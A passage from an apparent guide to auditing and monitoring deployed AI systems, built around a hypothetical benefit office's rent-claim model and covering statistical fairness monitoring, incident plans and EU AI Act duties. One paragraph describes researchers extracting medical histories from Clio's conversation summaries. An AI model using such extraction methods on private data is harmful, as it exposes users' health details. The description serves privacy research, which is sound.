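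The AstraZeneca audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, and it revealed problems that a test of one model could not have found. Staff in some parts of the company had not heard of the document that turned the principles into rules. Research staff tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. The company had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors needed its help to choose which projects to examine. When they asked how an outside partner had trained one system, an employee reported trying and failing to get the data.

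The approaching audit also prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and prepare better procedures, which may have justified much of the cost. But Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system behaved differently afterwards, and they acknowledge that this kind of audit cannot verify a system's effects. If the benefit office commissioned one, it might learn that nobody had told the home-visit team about the rules, but it would not find out how many subtenants with valid claims were waiting six weeks.

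### Testing the model or the product

Auditors can run thousands of technical tests and still examine something slightly different from what the public uses. Before the November 2026 US elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions that voters might ask. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the test had covered 151,872 answers by late October and that accuracy differed between English and Spanish.

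McQue (2026) reports the results for October in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a story for the American broadcaster NPR. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT one in ten.

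Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets other companies' software send questions straight to a model. The ordinary website uses the same model but may add standing instructions, a web search or a link to an official election site. Testers who use the developer interface may have to add these features themselves or do without them, so the answers they get could be worse than the ones voters see.

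The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the website. That weakens Anthropic's objection, although how much depends on how many questions the testers repeated there and whether they did so at about the same time. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers, so the October figure may be out of date.

It would be better for the testers to send the same questions through both routes on the same day and compare the answers in pairs. They should record the date, model version and settings each time. Results from the developer interface are still useful to a city that wants to build its own voting assistant on the model, because the city would have to supply the missing safeguards itself.

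Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, tested six chatbots for The Washington Post by requesting voter guides for addresses in every American county. They analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. The chatbots failed 48% of the time to say which congressional district an address was in, and one guide listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Election questions suit this kind of test because each address has a known district and ballot, whereas for a rent claim caseworkers first have to establish the right answer by hand.

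### Faults between the parts

The chatbot dispute is an example of a wider problem. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about "system integration audits", their term for audits that look beyond the model to how the parts of a system work together. They also cite an earlier count of measures for responsible AI, in which 57.3% examined the model and only 3% examined the full system.

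Aviation has had such audits since the 1960s. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show why they matter. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes largely to failures of integration. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to deal with its errors.

The review identifies three places where such faults arise, all of which exist at the benefit office:

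- **Between components of one system.** In the review's example, a transfer of patient records introduces formatting errors before a diagnostic model reads them. At the office, the program that reads scanned documents might turn a blurred photograph of a landlord's letter into an empty field.
- **Between the system and the people around it.** An auditor might study how doctors fit a model's advice into their decisions about which patients to treat first. At the office, the screen might show low scores in red, and caseworkers might take the colour as a warning of fraud.
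- **Between two AI systems.** A language model's summary of a patient's record may feed into another model that predicts risk. At the office, the chatbot might tell subtenants to leave the lease field empty, which lowers their score.

Small faults can add up along this chain. Suppose 100 subtenants have valid letters from their landlords, and the office has updated the rent model to accept such letters. The chatbot wrongly tells 10 of them not to attach the letter. The document reader fails on 18 of the other 90, so only 72 letters reach the model. Even if the model handles all 72 correctly, 28 people with valid claims will get low scores. An auditor who tests only the model, using clean, typed data, will miss both faults.

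To catch this, the office's auditors could follow a sample of real claims from the applicant's first click to the payment, and save the input and output at every handover. They should also submit their matched test cases through a copy of the public form instead of feeding them straight to the model. Then they would see the empty field and know which component caused it.

There is little evidence yet on which methods of this kind work best. About two thirds of the 58 documents propose a new approach instead of applying an existing one. The database searches date from November 2024, so they miss later work. Some audits described as covering a system measure only its model. Davis and colleagues cite, as an example, a melanoma detection study that reports only figures such as the model's sensitivity.

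Much of the difficulty is getting access, because different companies may own the system's parts. Only about a quarter of the documents discuss involving outside suppliers directly, and audits of linked AI systems usually examine each one separately. If the supplier of the document reader or the chatbot refuses to cooperate, the benefit office's auditors can still compare that component's inputs with its outputs, provided the office has kept both.

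## Monitoring between audits

The audit of the rent model covers March to August. If the supplier changes how the model scores an empty lease field in September, the next audit may be a year away, and hundreds of subtenants could wait too long for their money in the meantime. Monitoring should catch such a change sooner, but it requires records that the office must start keeping in advance and some statistics that are easy to get wrong.

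### What to record

Staff at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, use a commercial platform to find candidates for vacancies. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited five years of the agency's data, about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. The data included who reached each shortlist, but nobody had recorded the search words or filters that staff used, although the platform lets them filter by sex and age. The agency also had no record of the candidates a search left out, the reasons for each choice, or what employers did next.

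These gaps limited the audit's conclusions. Women reached the shortlist for full-time jobs about three quarters as often as men, but the audit could not establish whether the platform, the staff or the mix of candidates was responsible. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but none appeared in the data. Perhaps they never registered, searches excluded them, or someone removed them while cleaning the data.

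The benefit office can avoid most of this by logging six things for every application, including fast-tracked and abandoned ones.

| Record | At the benefit office | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The form as the model received it, after the document reader had filled in the lease field | Telling a fault in the model from a fault in the document reader |
| Output | The score, the rank and that month's cut-off | Finding who narrowly missed the fast track |
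| Version | Version numbers of the model, the document reader and the form | Connecting a change in the results with an update |
| Human decision | Whether a caseworker overruled the ranking, when and why | Separating the model's effect from the caseworker's |
| Later outcome | The payment date, the result of any check or appeal, and whether the applicant gave up | Measuring errors |
| Group | The answer to the question about subletting, and other characteristics that the law allows the office to record | Comparing groups |

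The last row is the hardest because laws often restrict records of ethnicity, religion or health. The office should settle with its lawyers what it may ask, who may see the answers and when to delete them. To prevent the answers from influencing a decision, it should also keep them out of the file that caseworkers read.

Even when the office is allowed to ask, some people won't answer. In Barcelona, 24% of the records lacked the candidate's gender. Suppose the office looks at 1,000 finished claims from the slow route and finds that 190 of 380 leaseholders (50%) and 152 of 380 subtenants (40%) got their money within six weeks. The other 240 applicants skipped the question about subletting, and 120 of them got their money in time. If those 120 were all subtenants and the rest of the 240 were leaseholders, the true rates would be 54% for subtenants and 38% for leaseholders, reversing the gap.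 Such an extreme split is very unlikely, but a smaller imbalance could still hide or exaggerate a problem. The office should publish the share of missing answers beside every comparison and track the people who skipped the question as a separate group.

### When the truth comes late, or never

Many of the measures in earlier sections compare a prediction with the real outcome, called the ground truth. At the benefit office, the ground truth is whether a claim was valid. The office learns this late for some claims and never for others.

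When outcomes arrive late, monitoring should compare cases after the same amount of time. Slow-route claims take about six weeks, so in mid-April the office knows the results of only the easiest March claims. Comparing those with all of January's claims would make March look misleadingly quick. The office should instead compare March and January applicants six weeks after each applied, and accept that the figure will always be at least six weeks behind.

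Selective outcomes are more misleading. Nobody checks the fast-track claims, so the office's ordinary records show the true outcomes only for people the model ranked low. The office can repeat the audit's random sample every month on a smaller scale. If caseworkers check 60 of the 600 fast-track claims and all 400 slow-route claims, each checked fast-track claim should count ten times in the totals because it represents ten claims.

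Some outcomes, such as evictions, never reach the office unless it asks. It can phone a sample of applicants, but otherwise it has to rely on measurements that don't need the truth. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review discussed at the end of this section, describe several:

- **Comparing outcomes instead of errors.** The office can compare how often each group reaches the fast track without knowing which claims were valid.
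- **Comparing this month's applications with earlier ones.** Suppose 20% of applicants used to be first-time claimants and now 50% are. One simple measure, the total variation distance, is the share of applications that would have to change category for the two months to match, here 30%.
- **Watching the model's confidence.** If the model gives more and more claims a middling score, it may be meeting cases unlike those it learned from.
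- **Running a second model on the same task.** Claims on which the two models disagree are good candidates for a manual check.

None of these measures errors directly. Naveed and colleagues note that a shift in the data may not affect performance. The model may also make more mistakes about subtenants while the applications look the same. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points to mathematical limits on what anyone can estimate about a model's performance or fairness without the true outcomes. Any method that gets round those limits has to assume something about how the world has changed. The monthly sample of checked claims is more work, but it needs no such assumption.

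### How many cases it takes

Suppose the office now monitors one figure, the share of slow-route claims it pays within six weeks. The share should be the same for both groups, but it is actually 50% for leaseholders and 40% for subtenants, and nobody knows this yet. How many claims would the office need to tell the gap from chance?

Statisticians usually answer after fixing two error rates. At the 5% level, a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. With 80% power, it detects a real gap of the stated size four times out of five. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

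n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates. With rates of 50% and 40%, the formula gives about 385 people per group. If 20 subtenants join the slow route each week, the office needs 19 weeks to reach that number and another six to learn what happened to the last ones.

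Gaps in rare outcomes take far longer to detect. Suppose the office pays an advance to 5% of leaseholders and 4% of subtenants on the slow route. The ratio between the groups is still 0.8, but the office now needs about 6,740 people per group, which takes nearly six and a half years at 20 a week. Shrinking the gap from ten percentage points to one would by itself multiply the sample by 100, but rates near zero vary less by chance, so the increase is about 17 times.

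The office can save some time by using all its leaseholders. If about 70 of them join the slow route each week, it needs only about 245 subtenants to detect the gap between 50% and 40%, which takes 12 weeks instead of 19. Adding more leaseholders would help little, because the shortage is of subtenants. The office could also choose a more common outcome to watch, or pool its data with other cities that use the same model. If none of this is enough, it should publicly state the smallest gap it can detect. A monthly chart may show no significant difference only because each month includes too few subtenants.

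### Fifty-two chances of a false alarm

If the office tests each week's claims as they come in, and there is no real difference between the groups, each test has a 95% chance of raising no alarm. The chance that all 52 tests raise no alarm is 0.95^52, or about 7%. So the office has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and it should expect two or three.

The weekly tests would also miss most real problems. With 20 people in each group, a test at the 5% level detects a gap between 50% and 40% only about one time in ten. An alarm is therefore only about twice as likely in a week with a ten-point gap as in a week with none, and staff would soon start ignoring alarms.

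Testing all the claims to date each week, rather than only the new ones, gives more power but doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. The 93% no longer applies because the tests overlap, but each test still adds another chance of a false alarm. The standard 5% guarantee applies to a single test whose date is chosen in advance.

The office could instead make each test stricter by dividing the 5% by 52. The chance of any false alarm in the year then stays below 5%, but a weekly test that was already weak becomes almost useless.

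Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, proposes another approach, based on the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a technique for catching slow drift. The monitor tolerates a gap of up to 11 percentage points between groups, adds up any excess, and raises an alarm when the total passes ten points. A steady gap of 13 points adds two points each time and sets off the alarm at the sixth measurement, and a single gap of 25 points sets it off at once.

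Narla tested the monitor on simulated shifts, not on drift in a live system, and most of the datasets used to build the models had thousands of records. The monitor would probably fail on the benefit office's weekly figures. With only 20 people in each group and rates around 50%, chance produces an average gap of about 13 points in either direction, so a perfectly fair system would set off the alarm within weeks. The office could use the method on quarterly figures or set the limits much higher.

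### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) offers a test that the office can check as often as it likes. In the test, an imaginary sceptic bets that the system is unfair. If the sceptic wins a lot of money, the system is probably unfair.

The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1. The office draws one leaseholder (A) and one subtenant (B) from the finished slow-route claims. Y is 1 for a person whose money arrived within six weeks and 0 for anyone else. The office then multiplies the wealth by:

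1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B)

Here λ is the stake, the share of the wealth that the sceptic risks on each pair. With a stake of 0.2, the wealth grows by 20% if only the leaseholder got the money in time, shrinks by 20% if only the subtenant did, and stays the same if both or neither did. The office repeats this with every new pair and raises an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 20.

The number 20 is 1 divided by 0.05, and it keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% however long the test runs. If the groups fare alike, a gain of 20% is as likely as a loss of 20%, so the average wealth stays at 1. Deciding when to stop can't change that average, just as a gambler can't beat a fair game by choosing when to go home. Suppose wealth reached 20 at some point for more than 5% of fair systems. A sceptic who always stopped there would average more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, since wealth in the other games can't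 fall below zero. That is impossible in a fair game, so wealth can reach 20 for at most 5% of fair systems. The general form of this argument is called Ville's inequality.

If the true rates are 50% and 40%, only the leaseholder gets the money in time in 30% of pairs, and only the subtenant does in 20%. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by 0.3 × ln 1.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.8, or about 0.01, per pair. Since ln 20 is about 3, the wealth reaches 20 after about 300 pairs, or 15 weeks at 20 pairs a week.

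In practice the office would need more pairs, partly because of luck. After 300 pairs, roughly a third of such tests would still not have reached 20, and it takes roughly 440 pairs to detect the gap four times out of five. The office also doesn't know the two rates, so it can't know that 0.2 is the best stake for them. Chugg and colleagues therefore start with a stake of zero and let a formula adjust it after each pair, up to a limit of one half in either direction. The sceptic bets too little while the stake is adjusting, which adds to the number of pairs needed. The stake can be negative, so the test also works if subtenants turn out to be the favoured group. The guarantee holds as long as the office sets each stake before it sees the next pair.

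The method is most useful when something goes badly wrong. If the subtenants' rate fell to 20%, even a bet with the fixed stake of 0.2 would reach 20 after about 60 pairs, and the office would know after three weeks of finished claims instead of waiting for a planned test.

A fixed stake drains the sceptic's money during long fair periods, because a 20% loss outweighs a 20% gain. After a year without a gap, the sceptic would be nearly bankrupt and would need a very long time to recover when a problem began. An adjustable stake stays close to zero while the groups fare alike, so the sceptic still has most of the money when a gap opens. Chugg and colleagues prove that their test still detects a gap that opens later and stays open, but it may miss one that closes again.

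Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated ordinary tests on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Repeating an uncorrected test was occasionally faster, but only with a very high rate of false alarms. A stricter version, which halves the permitted error with each new batch of data, was usually slower than betting. When they switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps, even the stricter version exceeded its permitted error rate in quite a few runs, but betting did not. These experiments used stored data and models the researchers had trained, so they don't show how well the method works when records are missing or staff pair the claims carelessly.

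The benefit office can extend the test in two ways. Because it has more leaseholders than subtenants, it can use the average result of several leaseholders in place of a single leaseholder's result. It can also check some kinds of claims more often than others, as with the fast-track sample, if it knows the chance of choosing each claim and weights the results to match. This slows the test but keeps the guarantee.

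The test takes longer when it allows a tolerance. The office may not care about a gap of one point, and its fairness criterion allows five. Chugg and colleagues handle this by playing two games, one for each direction, subtracting the tolerance from the difference each time and raising the alarm at 40 instead of 20. If the office allows five points here too and the true gap is ten, only the five points above the limit count as evidence. By the same calculation as before, with the best stake, the alarm comes after about 1,450 pairs, or more than 70 weeks. An office with few subtenants could run the test without a tolerance as an early warning and leave the exact size of the gap to the next audit.

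Outsiders can use sequential tests too. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes an auditor who submits test cases to a deployed model one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is clear, which saves queries when each one costs money. The method adapts to whether the auditor sees only the decision or also the underlying score. However, a test based on scores does not exactly test the decisions, which are what affect people.

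### Monitoring a constraint under uncertainty

Betting fits a broader proposal by Vadlamani and colleagues, who want to treat all auditing as monitoring for constraint violations under uncertainty. A constraint is a property the system must keep, such as a gap of at most five points. The auditor has only a noisy estimate of the true gap, based on incomplete data, so a plain "pass" or "fail" would overstate what the auditor knows. Under the proposal, the auditor instead keeps estimating the risk that the system is violating the constraint, and someone steps in when that risk passes an agreed level.

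The benefit office's monthly report would then give the gap as "probably between minus two and ten points" instead of "four points, within the limit". A reader who would have been reassured by the single figure could see from the range that the office doesn't yet know whether it is keeping its promise to stay within the limit.

Vadlamani and colleagues list conformal prediction as one set of tools for this. A conformal method turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. To build it for the rent model, the office would take 99 past claims that caseworkers have checked, score how far off the model was on each, and find the 90th smallest score. For a new claim, it would score both possible answers, "valid" and "invalid", and keep each one whose score is no higher than that.

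The model gives one answer for clear claims and both answers for doubtful ones. If it gives both answers much more often for subtenants' claims than for leaseholders' claims, its predictions are less certain for subtenants, and the office might send all such claims to a caseworker.

The 90% holds only if the claims are exchangeable, meaning that the new claim and the 99 old ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. This is a weaker assumption than the usual one, that every case is an independent draw from the same source. But it fails if a factory closes and the new applicants differ from the old, or if applicants learn what raises their score. Because the 99 checked claims must resemble the new ones, the method still needs the monthly sample to supply recent claims with known outcomes.

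The guarantee is also an average over everybody. If one applicant in ten is a subtenant, the sets could contain the right answer for 92% of leaseholders but only 72% of subtenants, and still do so for 90% of applicants overall. Newer methods add fairness requirements to deal with this. One of them, Conformal Fairness, audits the predictor on a further set of cases, which must be exchangeable with those used to build it.

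Vadlamani and colleagues set out a research agenda and report no trial on a live system.

Software can run many of these checks between audits. Accountants call this continuous auditing and have discussed it since the late 1980s. A program compares each transaction with fixed rules soon after it happens and passes the exceptions to a person. CSIRO's *Continuous RAI Validator*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, describes a component that checks an AI system's outputs against its ethical requirements at set intervals and sends an alert when one fails. CSIRO lists commercial products that already work this way, including Amazon's SageMaker, and says the main drawback is that some risks are hard to quantify. The benefit office could automate the check on payment times, but could hardly automate checking whether applicants understand their right to a review. Someone also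 has to test the program itself now and then, for example by feeding it invented data with a known gap to see whether it sends an alert.

### Assistants that people use for anything

The rent model does one thing, so the office knows what to count. It can't list in advance what to count for its general-purpose chatbot, because people may ask about forms, debts, a violent landlord or their homework, and the chatbot could make a mistake on any of these. Before measuring how well it answers, the office has to find out what people use it for, and the conversations that would show this are full of private details.

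Anthropic built Clio to study conversations with its Claude assistant without people reading them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model records each conversation's topic and other features. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and short summary for each group. Analysts see only the groups, arranged from broad themes to narrow ones.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. A model leaves private details out of its notes on each conversation, and then out of its summary of each group of conversations. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations. Finally, another model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information, including details that could identify a small village or business.

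Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics it knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Anthropic detected no private information in the final summaries from 5,000 real conversations. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio has also found things nobody was looking for, such as a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines.

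These are the provider's own tests, and Tamkin and colleagues say they can't give a formal guarantee of privacy. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with real ones from a public dataset, and extracted medical histories from the summaries. With 100,000 chats in the data, the attack stayed precise but worked on fewer of them. The researchers did not attack the live system, which may have had other defences.

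*Urania* (2025) proposes a system with a formal privacy guarantee. It uses differential privacy, which adds carefully measured randomness so that the published result hardly depends on any one person's conversation. The system groups chats by keywords and releases only results that meet this standard, so its privacy doesn't depend on a language model following instructions. But randomness that barely changes a count of 2,000 can make a count of 12 unreliable.

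How much detail an analyst loses to aggregation depends on the question. Anthropic's *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI? (2025)* repeated an analysis of how people use Claude at work, using only Clio's groups instead of individual conversations. The results were similar for many questions about broad patterns, such as which occupations use AI most.

Summaries of conversations may not reveal harm to a small group. Suppose the office's chatbot has 2,000 conversations a month and wrongly tells 12 subtenants to leave the lease field empty. A summary might read "help with filling in the rent form", which is accurate but doesn't show the mistake. If the system did group the 12 subtenants' conversations separately, it might drop the group for being too small, under a rule that protects their privacy but would also hide the harm to them.

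This requires somebody to read conversations. If a reviewer reads 100 of the 2,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 12 is about 46%, and the reviewer would have to read about 440 to raise that to 95%. If summaries show that 150 conversations dealt with leases, the reviewer can read all 150 and would probably find most of the 12. The office should still read some at random, because a few may be in the wrong group.

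Human review also has drawbacks. Reviewers see people's debts and illnesses. Tamkin and colleagues add that the work can be repetitive and distressing, and that no team could read the millions of messages a large provider receives each day. The benefit office's 2,000 conversations are few enough to review. The office should tell users that staff may read a sample, remove names first, and let only a few trained people read it.

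Users can also help by reporting harmful answers, and *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends systems for this. Such reports cover uses that nobody thought to test. But the 12 subtenants probably wouldn't report the advice, because they don't know it was wrong.

### What organisations monitor in practice

Naveed and colleagues offer the broadest recent view of monitoring practice. They reviewed 136 publications, of which 100 were academic and 36 were white papers, website articles and similar material from companies and other practitioners. They left out large language models.

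The publications mostly deal with technical performance, most often the model's accuracy, changes in the incoming data, and anomalies in that data. Fairness and safety get moderate attention. Privacy, trust and environmental impact appear only in academic work, and just one publication covers business results. To detect changes in data, most authors use standard statistical tests and distance measures, such as the total variation distance.

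The four tools that the publications mention most often are free and open source:

- **Grafana** draws dashboards.
- **Prometheus** collects measurements of how a service is running.
- **MLflow** tracks a model's performance.
- **Evidently** detects changes in data and falling performance.

According to the review, Evidently is the only one of these that monitors any "responsible" qualities such as fairness. Many paid products offer fairness checks, but few open-source tools or cloud services do. An office could install the other three and still not know whether its system treats subtenants fairly.

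Nearly half of the publications propose methods that need no ground truth, which suggests that it is often unavailable. Only half mention any way of logging monitoring data. Practitioners' publications mention logging far more often than academic ones, perhaps because academics consider it too obvious to include.

All this is indirect evidence of what organisations do, because Naveed and colleagues counted publications and did not survey organisations. More than half of the publications included only tests in a laboratory or on small examples, and almost a quarter included no evaluation. Only 13.2% included an evaluation in industry or with practitioners, and those concentrated on accuracy, changing data and data quality. Many methods for monitoring fairness have therefore been published, but there are very few published accounts of using them in practice.

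Naveed and colleagues also cite research finding that practitioners typically decide what to monitor based on past incidents, intuition, or trial and error. That works well enough for crashes and slow servers, which everyone notices. But a subtenant's wait of six weeks instead of one may never be logged as an incident, so the office has to decide to measure that wait before anyone complains.

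## Acting on what monitoring finds

Suppose the benefit office's test on payment times raises an alarm in October because fewer subtenants than leaseholders are getting their money within six weeks. The head of the office could put it down to chance, ask the software company to look into it, or wait for the next audit. All three are easy to defend if nobody has agreed what an alarm means, and the people choosing would have to do the extra work themselves. So the office should decide how it will respond before the first alarm.

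### From a number to a decision

AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, uses an insulin pump to explain the first step in its guide to monitoring. A blood sugar reading of 115 mg/dL is data, and it becomes an indicator when it has an acceptable range (70 to 99 mg/dL) and a consequence for falling outside it (a closer look at the patient's condition). The office's fairness criterion already has a limit of five percentage points and a person who must act, but it doesn't yet include the action that person must take.

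A fixed limit can also miss a steady decline. In another of AESIA's examples, a system that must stay above 98% accuracy scores 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.2% in successive tests. It passes every time, and only someone who has kept the earlier results will see that it is getting worse. The guide also recommends sending alerts by more than one route, and sending regular messages when all is well, because otherwise staff could assume that the system is fine when the monitor has stopped working.

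The plan below would fit on one page. The deadlines and job titles are invented.

| | Level 1: investigate | Level 2: restrict | Level 3: stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The test on payment times raises an alarm, a measure worsens three months in a row, or two people report the same fault | The measured gap in the fairness test is above five points but could be chance, a wrongly delayed applicant gets an eviction notice, or a Level 1 alarm is still unexplained after ten working days | The whole likely range of the gap is above five points, the software refuses claims without a caseworker, or the office can't tell which version is running |
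| **Who decides** | Monitoring lead | Head of the benefit office, or the deputy | Head or deputy, or the monitoring lead if neither answers |
| **Deadline** | Start within two working days, explain in writing within ten | Two working days | Same day |
| **The ranking** | Continues | Continues, but a caseworker sees every claim without a lease within a week | Stops, and the fallback begins |
| **Applicants** | The office pays any wrongly delayed claim it finds | It also pays an advance to anyone at risk of eviction | It also writes to everyone the fault may have delayed |
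| **Who must be told** | Head of the benefit office | Software company and tenants' association | City council, and any authority the law names |
| **What ends the alarm** | A written explanation that a colleague has checked | A repair, and a check on new claims | A repair that someone outside the project has checked |

A Level 1 investigation takes only a few hours, so weak evidence is enough to start one. Stopping the ranking could delay 600 payments a month, so that step requires strong evidence or a very serious fault. The audit described earlier estimated the gap at between 20 and 34 points, which would have triggered Level 3 immediately.

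The plan makes it easier to stop the ranking than to restart it. The head of the office chose the model and has to meet payment targets, so may be too quick to believe a repair has worked.

The fallback needs as much thought as the alarm. Caseworkers handle about 400 claims a month, so if all 1,000 monthly claims went to them, the backlog would grow by 600 a month. The office could instead have a member of staff spend five minutes on each application, checking identity, rent and proof of tenancy against a short checklist and accepting a landlord's letter as evidence. It would pay the claims that pass and send the rest to caseworkers in order of arrival. The checks would take about 83 hours a month, roughly half of one full-time job. Staff should occasionally practise the process for a day, and log the results by group, because a checklist can also be unfair.

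### Putting things right for people already affected

Repairing a model helps the people it assesses afterwards. AESIA's guide describes a company whose monitoring reveals that a promotion system disadvantages employees of a certain ethnicity or gender. The team removes the bias, keeps measuring and records what happened. The example doesn't mention the employees the system had already passed over.

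The benefit office can estimate how many people it owes something. If 20 subtenants a week were sent to the slow route, about 520 were sent there during the six months of the audit. By the audit's figures, 40% of them, or 208, had valid claims. If the ranking had delayed subtenants' valid claims at the same rate as leaseholders', about 89 of these people would still have been delayed. The unfair gap therefore delayed about 119 people, but nobody can tell which of the 208 they were.

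The office should therefore offer all 208 the same remedy, without asking anyone to prove that the model caused their delay. It has already paid them the rent money, but some will have had late fees, overdraft charges or court costs. It should contact them itself, since people who don't know about the fault won't apply for compensation. It also has to look for applicants who gave up, since they are not among the 208 whose claims were found valid. The city may have to help anyone who was evicted find another home.

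### Checking that the repair worked

The office should repeat the test that revealed the fault. If the old gap of 27 points were still there, comparing about 45 valid claims from each group would probably reveal it. Showing that the gap is now within five points takes about 790 from each group, even if the gap has vanished. At about 17 valid claims from subtenants a week, the smaller test takes about three weeks, plus the time caseworkers need to judge the claims, and the larger one takes most of a year. The office could restart the ranking after the smaller test and keep checking extra claims by hand until it has enough for the larger one.

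It should also look at groups and measures that had no problem before, since Amsterdam's repair of one bias widened other gaps.

AESIA warns of two further problems. First, figures can improve even though the system hasn't changed, because people adjust what they feed into it. At the benefit office, a charity might learn to upload any document into the lease field. Second, a model may be retrained on its own decisions. If a promotion system favours certain employees, and the company then trains it on the list of people who were promoted, retraining will strengthen that preference. AESIA recommends keeping a control sample of cases that people decide without the system. The benefit office could keep a small random set of claims out of the ranking as its control sample, and also use it to judge the repaired model.

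### What the EU will require

A European benefit office's plan would have to account for two articles of the AI Act, although neither will bind the supplier of a system like the rent model before December 2027. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its life, in proportion to its risks. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data, some of which may come from deployers, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems.

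The provider has to write a monitoring plan and keep it with the system's technical documentation. AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding, recommends including:

- each indicator, with its source, its normal range and the risk it tracks
- how the software collects the indicators, and how long the provider keeps them
- every alert, and the result that sets it off
- the continuous and periodic checks, with their frequency and the person responsible
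- a blank incident report
- the training for everyone involved.

The guide's minimum list of indicators includes error rates, response times and equipment temperature, but nothing that compares outcomes between groups. The guide says providers should choose indicators based on their own risk assessment, so a supplier that had never heard of the subtenants could follow the guide carefully and still miss them.

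The guide may also need revision. It dates from December 2025, when the Act still required the European Commission to set a binding template for the plan. Under the amending law, the Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template.

Article 73 covers serious incidents. The Act counts an incident or malfunction as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in each country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an official web page with the amended text, gives these limits:

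| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The time runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. These periods are maximums, because the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. It may send an incomplete report first. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

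A companion guide from AESIA (2025) applies this to a system that awards financial aid to poor families. An alarm shows staff at the benefit office, which is the deployer, that the system is ignoring requests from a group such as single-parent families, and they contact the provider. The provider must notify the authority if this is discrimination. If the staff can't reach the provider, the office must notify the authority itself. It should therefore keep contact details for both the provider and the authority in its plan.

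The guide is worth checking against the law on two points. Its list of deadlines leaves widespread infringements out of the two-day limit. It also suggests that the provider of an aid system has to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Under the Act, this narrower duty applies only to providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, and an ordinary software company may not have any. If a fault in the rent model seriously harmed someone's health, the company would probably have to report that too.

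The subtenants' delays might not be reportable. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits the fundamental-rights category to breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. One example is a credit score that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Delaying people without a lease might be comparable if most of them belonged to an ethnic minority, but otherwise it could be unfair without breaking any law that protects fundamental rights. Eviction isn't on the Act's list of harms either, so the office's own limits have to be stricter than the law's.

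The reporting duty also affects when the provider should start repairs. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. The European Commission's draft gives software updates, overwritten training data and edited log files as examples of risky changes. An engineer who rushes out a fix could destroy the evidence. It should be safer to switch the ranking off, copy the model, settings and logs, notify the authority and then start the repair.

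### Reports from outside

Applicants, charities and researchers will notice things the office doesn't measure. Some will report incidents, and others will report flaws, which are weaknesses that may not have hurt anyone yet, such as a document reader that turns photographs of landlords' letters into empty fields. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls an event an incident only if it causes harm, and a "hazard" if it could. This affects comparisons between collections of reports, because one that accepts near misses will be larger.

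The office needs an address for such reports, a deadline for answering them, and a form that doesn't require technical knowledge. AESIA's sample incident report asks for a plain description of the system, what went wrong, when it began, how many systems were affected and what anyone has done about it. It also has room for settings and log extracts, which the office's staff would have to add. People who report problems may need protection as well. Outside auditors are vulnerable to retaliation from companies, according to *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a review of which audits had consequences. The office could promise that a report will never affect anyone's claim, and contractually require the supplier not to sue people who test the system in good faith.

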